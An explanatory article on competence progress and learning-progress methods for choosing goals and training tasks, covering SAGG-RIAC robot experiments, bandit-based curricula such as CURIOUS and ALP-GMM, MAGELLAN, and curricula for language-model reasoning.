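Competence progress is improvement in reaching chosen goals or solving tasks, rather than in predicting what will happen. An agent that follows it records its successes instead of its prediction errors, and practises where that record is changing fastest. Oudeyer's group turned to it because IAC and its successor R-IAC worked poorly on robots with many joints. Researchers also use the same rule to choose training tasks for neural networks, which has become one of the main uses of learning progress.

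### Predicting well and doing little

A world model, also called a forward model, predicts the effect of an action. An inverse model supplies an action for a desired effect. IAC and R-IAC reward a robot for improving its forward model, whether or not the predictions are useful. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) gives the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push it in ten directions. The robot is rewarded for each new way because it learns to predict the effects of more movements, but it still can't send the ball to the left.

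The waste grows with the number of joints. An arm with 15 joints that can each take ten positions has 10¹⁵ postures. If the hand moves only in a plane, a grid of 1,000 squares might cover everywhere it can go, and one good posture per square would be enough for reaching. Baranes and Oudeyer estimate that R-IAC works for up to nine or ten control dimensions. Beyond that, the robot can't collect enough examples in each region to compare progress between regions.

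To solve this, they let the robot choose a goal, such as a place for its hand, and explore only the movements that help it get there. They called the algorithm SAGG-RIAC, for Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It divides the space of goals into regions, much as IAC divides the space of sensor readings and actions.

### SAGG-RIAC step by step

The version for a robot arm repeats five steps:

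1. It chooses a goal. In 70% of cases it picks a region with a probability that rises with the region's competence progress, then a random goal inside it. In 20% it picks a random goal anywhere. In the other 10% it picks a region by progress, then a goal near the one on which it did worst there.
2. It tries to reach the goal. From stored examples of how small joint movements shifted its hand, it calculates the movement that should bring the hand closer. If the result is too far from what it expected, it makes a series of small random movements (20 in most of the experiments) to improve its model around that posture.
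3. It stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of time. The usual limit allows one and a half times the movement that a direct path would take.
4. It scores the attempt.
5. It updates the region's progress, and splits the region once it holds a set number of goals. It chooses the cut by the difference in progress, as R-IAC does, with a preference for halves of similar size.

The score in step 4 is

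competence = −(final distance from the goal) / (initial distance from the goal)

with a minimum of −1. If the hand starts 40 units from the goal and ends 10 units away, its competence is −0.25. A region's progress is calculated from its last ζ attempts:

progress = |sum of the older half − sum of the newer half| / ζ

If average competence rises from −0.6 to −0.4 between the two halves, progress is 0.1. A fall from −0.4 to −0.6 also gives 0.1, because the formula uses an absolute value. Baranes and Oudeyer wanted the robot to return to a region where its skill was declining, for example because part of its body had broken.

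Failed attempts are useful too. When a robot's hand misses a goal, it still reaches some other point, which the robot can store as a goal achieved. This gives the robot many more scores than goals and helps it find the limits of its reach.

### Arms, a walking robot and a fishing rod

In one simulation, an arm with 15 joints could reach less than a ninth of the space from which it drew its goals. It began with goals near its resting position, then for a time chose almost only unreachable ones. Baranes and Oudeyer attribute this to measuring progress as the absolute value of the change in competence. The first splits of the goal space had produced large regions that were unreachable except for a sliver at the edge, where the arm had already succeeded. As it tried goals elsewhere in these regions, its average competence fell, and the fall counted as progress. The failures also gave the robot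 the data it needed to split off the slivers, after which it spent most of its time on reachable goals.

Baranes and Oudeyer compared four methods to separate the effect of having goals from the effect of choosing them by progress. The arm chose either goals or movements, either at random or by progress. They ran each method 15 times and tested the arm on 100 reachable positions. When nearly all goals were within reach, both methods that chose goals did better than both that chose movements. Choosing goals by progress worked better than choosing them at random, but R-IAC, which chose movements by prediction progress, did worse than choosing movements at random. So most of the advantage over R-IAC came from having goals.

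Choosing goals by progress mattered more when most goals were impossible. In a goal space 100 times as large as the reachable area, only SAGG-RIAC learned well, because randomly chosen goals were nearly always out of reach. In spaces 400 and 900 times as large, SAGG-RIAC did worse than random movements. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still has to set rough limits on the goals.

They also tried the algorithm on three other robots.

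| Robot | What it controlled | What a goal specified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm with noisy motors | 8 joints | Position of the hand, 2 numbers | Concentrated on reachable goals after the 57th |
| Simulated four-legged walker | 24 settings for leg movements | Position and direction, 3 numbers | Lowest error of the four methods after 1,000 trials |
| Simulated arm with a fishing rod | 4 joint speeds | Where the float lands, 2 numbers | Lower error than random movements after 1,000 casts that hit the water |

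After 10,000 trials, the walker that followed competence progress had covered almost twice the forward and backward range of the other methods, and up to three times their sideways range. *Active learning and artificial curiosity for fast lifelong learning of sensorimotor skills* reports that SAGG-RIAC sped up learning by "orders of magnitude" on the walking and fishing tasks, which is more than these figures show. The fishing experiment compared SAGG-RIAC only with random movements, so it can't separate the benefit of setting goals from the benefit of following progress.

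### Three tasks, signed and absolute

If a designer supplies a list of tasks, the agent doesn't need regions. It faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The player sees only what the chosen machine pays, so they have to balance trying other machines against using the best one found so far. Here the machines are tasks and the reward is learning progress. Progress on a task changes as the agent learns, so the agent has to keep checking the tasks.

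Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used a simple bandit rule for a simulated robot arm. The arm had four kinds of goal, which were to reach a point, push a cube, pick up a cube and place it, and stack one cube on another. In a tenth of its episodes, the agent tested itself on a random kind of goal. Its progress LP on each kind was its success rate over the latest tests minus the rate over the same number of tests before them. With N kinds of goal, it chose kind i with probability

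pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σ|LPⱼ|

where ε is the share of random choices.

An invented example shows what the absolute value does. An agent has mastered task A, is learning task B, and can't do task C. A fifth of its choices are random. Between checks, the success rate on A or B falls by 20 points if the task gets 7% of the practice, rises by 10 if it gets about half, and rises by 20 if it gets nearly all, up to a maximum of 90%. Before the first check, the agent practised mostly B, so its success rate fell from 90% to 70% on A and rose from 30% to 50% on B. The signed version of the rule counts a fall as zero progress.

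| Check | Signed: success on A, B | Signed: next practice on A, B, C | Absolute: success on A, B | Absolute: next practice on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 50% | 7%, 87%, 7% | 70%, 50% | 47%, 47%, 7% |
| 2 | 50%, 70% | 7%, 87%, 7% | 80%, 60% | 47%, 47%, 7% |
| 3 | 30%, 90% | 7%, 87%, 7% | 90%, 70% | 47%, 47%, 7% |
| 4 | 10%, 90% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 90%, 80% | 7%, 87%, 7% |

With signed progress, the agent ignores A until B has stopped improving, and by then it has forgotten nearly all of A. With absolute progress, it returns to A after the first loss of skill. Absolute progress doesn't prevent forgetting, because once A has recovered and levelled off, the agent neglects it again until it loses some skill. As an earlier section showed, forgetting and relearning can also be a source of false reward. That is less of a danger here, because the designer wants the agent to keep all its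 skills and uses progress only to direct its practice.

Colas and colleagues also used the probabilities to decide which stored experiences the network should learn from. For example, if the agent knocks a cube while trying to reach a point, it can reuse that attempt as practice in pushing. Their agent coped better with impossible goals, forgetting and changes to its body than one that chose its goals at random.

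### Which signal should train a network?

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017), Graves, Bellemare and colleagues applied the bandit approach to ordinary network training, where each task is a source of examples. After each batch of examples from a task, they measured progress, divided it by the processing time and used the result as the bandit's reward. They compared several measures of progress. The simplest, prediction gain, is the network's loss on a batch before training on it minus its loss on the same batch afterwards.

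Prediction gain has the fault of any score that tests a model on what it has just learned. Graves and colleagues worked out the size of the error for small training steps. With a learning rate α, it comes to

expected prediction gain = true progress + α × (variance of the gradient)

The gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the network's weights, and it varies most when examples contradict one another. A model that already gives heads a 50% chance on a fair coin still raises its estimate a little after each head and lowers it after each tail. If the learning rate α is 0.1 and the model adjusts the log-odds of heads, each update reduces its loss on the toss it has just seen by about 0.025, but it predicts the next toss no better. The coin therefore keeps producing prediction gain. A second measure, self-prediction gain, removes this bias by testing the model on a fresh batch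 from the same task, but its results vary more by chance.

Other measures reward growth in the information stored in the network's weights. If training minimizes the total description length, the network should add complexity mainly when it finds a pattern that generalizes.

The best measure depended on how the network was trained. One test had 169 tasks, in which the network had to repeat a sequence of up to 13 items up to 13 times. Networks that trained only on the hardest task learned nothing. When one measure of complexity was used to choose tasks, networks solved the hardest task about twice as fast as when they chose evenly among all the tasks, but another complexity measure did much worse than even choice. On 20 kinds of simple question about short stories, prediction gain clearly beat even choice, self-prediction gain beat it by less, and the other measures did about as well as even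 choice or worse. Prediction gain probably did best here, despite its bias, because none of these tasks resembled the coin.

Graves and colleagues were surprised by how well choosing tasks uniformly at random worked. They suggest that the network in effect still follows a curriculum, because the tasks on which it is improving fastest also produce the largest changes in its weights.

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* reports a similar pattern. Its teacher program chooses a student's tasks by the slopes of the learning curves, and counts falls in performance as well as rises. When the student was a network learning to add numbers of up to nine digits, versions of the teacher that used the absolute slope beat the best hand-made curriculum. When the program varied the lengths of the two numbers separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat, and choosing evenly among the tasks was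 competitive. The gains were larger in a Minecraft maze with up to four rooms, separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the full maze made no progress, and one that divided its practice evenly among five versions of the maze learned slowly. The teacher did about as well as a hand-made schedule. Each result is an average of only three runs.

A theoretical model helps explain why the maze benefited more than the sums. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that has to hit a target. If the agent finds out after every miss how far off it was, learning time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance. If only near hits bring a noticeable reward, learning time grows exponentially with the square of that distance. By the paper's formulas, starting five target widths away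 instead of three lengthens learning by about 15% in the first case and makes it about 700 times as long in the second. Learning sums is like the first case, since the network gets a correction on every example, and the maze is like the second, since the agent gets no feedback until it reaches the end.

### Tasks without a list

Some tasks can be described only by continuous settings, such as the height and spacing of obstacles. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for such tasks, ALP-GMM, in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*. After each attempt, ALP-GMM measures progress as the absolute difference between the score on that task and the score on the most similar earlier task. It then fits a few overlapping bell curves to the latest 250 tasks and their progress, and draws most new tasks from the curves with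 the highest average progress. It picks a fifth of the tasks at random.

The student was a simulated two-legged walker on tracks with stumps. Most tracks were impossible for a walker with short legs. After 20 million steps, it had mastered 14.9% of the test tracks with ALP-GMM and 8.6% with an adapted version of R-IAC, both better than with randomly chosen tracks. A hand-made curriculum reached more than 20% because its designer knew where the easy tracks were. With normal legs, the hand-made curriculum led for the first 10 million steps but then fell back, and ALP-GMM finished best.

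Selecting tasks by learning progress alone also allows endless trivial ones, such as fetching two logs, then three. OMNI, a system from 2023, therefore combines learning progress with a language model that identifies interesting tasks.

### Predicting progress over 25,000 goals

A bandit needs enough attempts at each task to detect a change. In 2021 Kanitscheider and others used absolute progress to choose tasks in Minecraft, and regularly tested their agent on every task. Such tests also reveal improvement on tasks that the agent hasn't practised. But with 25,000 goals, testing each one once takes 25,000 episodes. If the agent relies on its ordinary attempts, 500,000 episodes give it an average of only 20 per goal. Grouping the goals solves this, but someone has to choose the groups.

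Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to estimate its own success rate on any goal written in words. The model reads the goal, and a small network turns the model's internal representation of it into a probability of success, C(g). Both learn from the outcomes of recent attempts. The program also keeps earlier versions of the estimator, and calculates progress on goal g as

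ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Similar goals have similar representations, so success at growing one plant raises the estimate for other plants. Keeping the language model fixed gave poor results because its original representations did not separate possible goals from impossible ones.

Gaven and colleagues used a text game called Little-Zoo, in which the player picks up objects, uses water to grow plants, and feeds plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because something was missing from the scene, and only about 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore. The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters. They ran each method eight times.

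Among the methods without hand-made groups, only MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success on every kind of goal. Agents that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. The next table shows the average error in predicting success on goals that the agents had never practised.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record per goal | Hand-made groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
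| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The separate records contain no information about new goals, so they always predict failure. This prediction was correct for the carnivores only because those agents never learned to grow a carnivore.

Hand-made groups had only slightly better estimates, but they still led to faster learning because random exploration works better with them. MAGELLAN explores by picking a goal at random, so 80% of these picks are impossible and one in 1,000 is a carnivore. With five groups, one of which holds all the impossible goals, a random pick lands on a carnivore one time in five. During a plateau like this, how the agent explores matters more than its estimates of progress. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals during such a plateau, the agent with hand-made groups found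 the next learnable goals sooner. When they replaced the goals while the agent was improving at growing carnivores, MAGELLAN did about as well as the groups.

A learned estimator's corrections to its own estimates can also look like progress, as they did with Schmidhuber's confidence module. If the estimator first predicts a 50% chance of success on an impossible goal and later corrects this to zero, the formula records progress of 0.5. MAGELLAN begins with entirely random choices, which should give the estimator time to correct such errors. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing from their small model and controlled game to real-world learning.

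### The rival rule: practise what succeeds half the time

A simpler rule is to choose tasks with a middling success rate, for example by weighting each task by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This weight is highest at 50% and zero for tasks at which the agent always succeeds or always fails. In the example with tasks A, B and C, the weights at the first check would be 0.21 for A, 0.25 for B and zero for C. The agent would divide its practice almost as it does with absolute progress, and it would also return to A, but it would not have to compare success rates at two points in time.

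A rule that uses an agent's success rate on a task is less sensitive to chance than one that uses its progress. An agent with 20 attempts at a task can use them all to estimate one success rate. To measure progress, it has to compare the first ten with the last ten, and the chance variation in that difference is twice as large.

But middling difficulty, like Berlyne's intermediate novelty, does not guarantee progress. Portelas and colleagues object that an agent can get stuck on tasks where its success rate has levelled off at an intermediate value. In the extreme case, the rule would always give the highest possible weight to guessing a coin toss, because the agent succeeds half the time and never improves.

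In practice, absolute progress is only partly protected against this trap. If an agent compares two windows of 50 coin guesses, the absolute difference in success rate averages 0.08 by chance, nearly as much as the real gains of 0.10 in the three-task example. At a steady success rate of 95%, the average is only 0.035. Chance therefore biases absolute progress towards tasks with middling success rates. ALP-GMM compares single attempts. If it scored them only as pass or fail, two results at a steady success rate p would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so its average absolute progress would be twice the rival rule. Portelas and colleagues used graded scores, which avoid this exact equivalence.

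### Choosing problems for language models

Language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning often use a group-relative method. The model writes several answers to a problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight answers per problem, this happens about 66% of the time at a success rate of 5% or 95%, 17% of the time at 20%, and less than 1% of the time at 50%. The model is therefore more likely to learn from a problem with a middling success rate, which gives the rival rule a better justification here than it has for robots. But what it learns may not be useful, because a yes-or-no question that the model can only guess also produces mixed results.

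Recent methods try to predict which problems will be worth the computation. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats categories of problem, such as mathematics, coding and planning, as the arms of a bandit, and updates the value of each as the model changes. *Actor-Curator* (2026) uses a bandit to select individual problems, with the aim of improving the model. Its objective is the model's average score over a fixed range of problems, so a problem can be selected because training on it helps with others.

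*Manifold Bandits* (2026) warns that always picking the problems with the strongest immediate signal may cover too little of the subject, which can hurt the model's performance on new problems. Its method arranges problems in a tree that reflects how the model organizes them, and accounts for how practice on one problem affects related ones. MAGELLAN uses a similar idea when it shares estimates among similar goals.

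### Robots in 2026

In *TEACH*, Chaudhary and Behera (2026) study robots that learn to reach many goals. They measure progress on a goal by how much an estimate of the robot's expected reward for it has varied over a recent period, because they consider the difference between two such estimates too noisy. In 11 simulated manipulation and maze navigation tasks, they report consistent improvements over other curricula, including one that favours goals of intermediate difficulty. But variance doesn't depend on the order of the estimates, so the measure can't distinguish steady improvement from an estimate that fluctuates. For example, estimates of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 have the same variance as 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5.

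Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *TransCurriculum*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot to run fast. They divided the combinations of commanded speed, terrain, friction and load into 4,000 bins. A second network predicts the reward, the chance of success and the progress in each bin, but the rule that chooses the next bins uses only the predicted reward. It starts from bins where the robot already succeeds and spreads to their neighbours. The real robot reached 4.1 metres per second on carpet. The paper lists 2.5 metres per second for LP-ACRL, a curriculum that follows learning progress, but that was on a different robot, the ANYmal, so we can't tell from the two speeds which rule is better.
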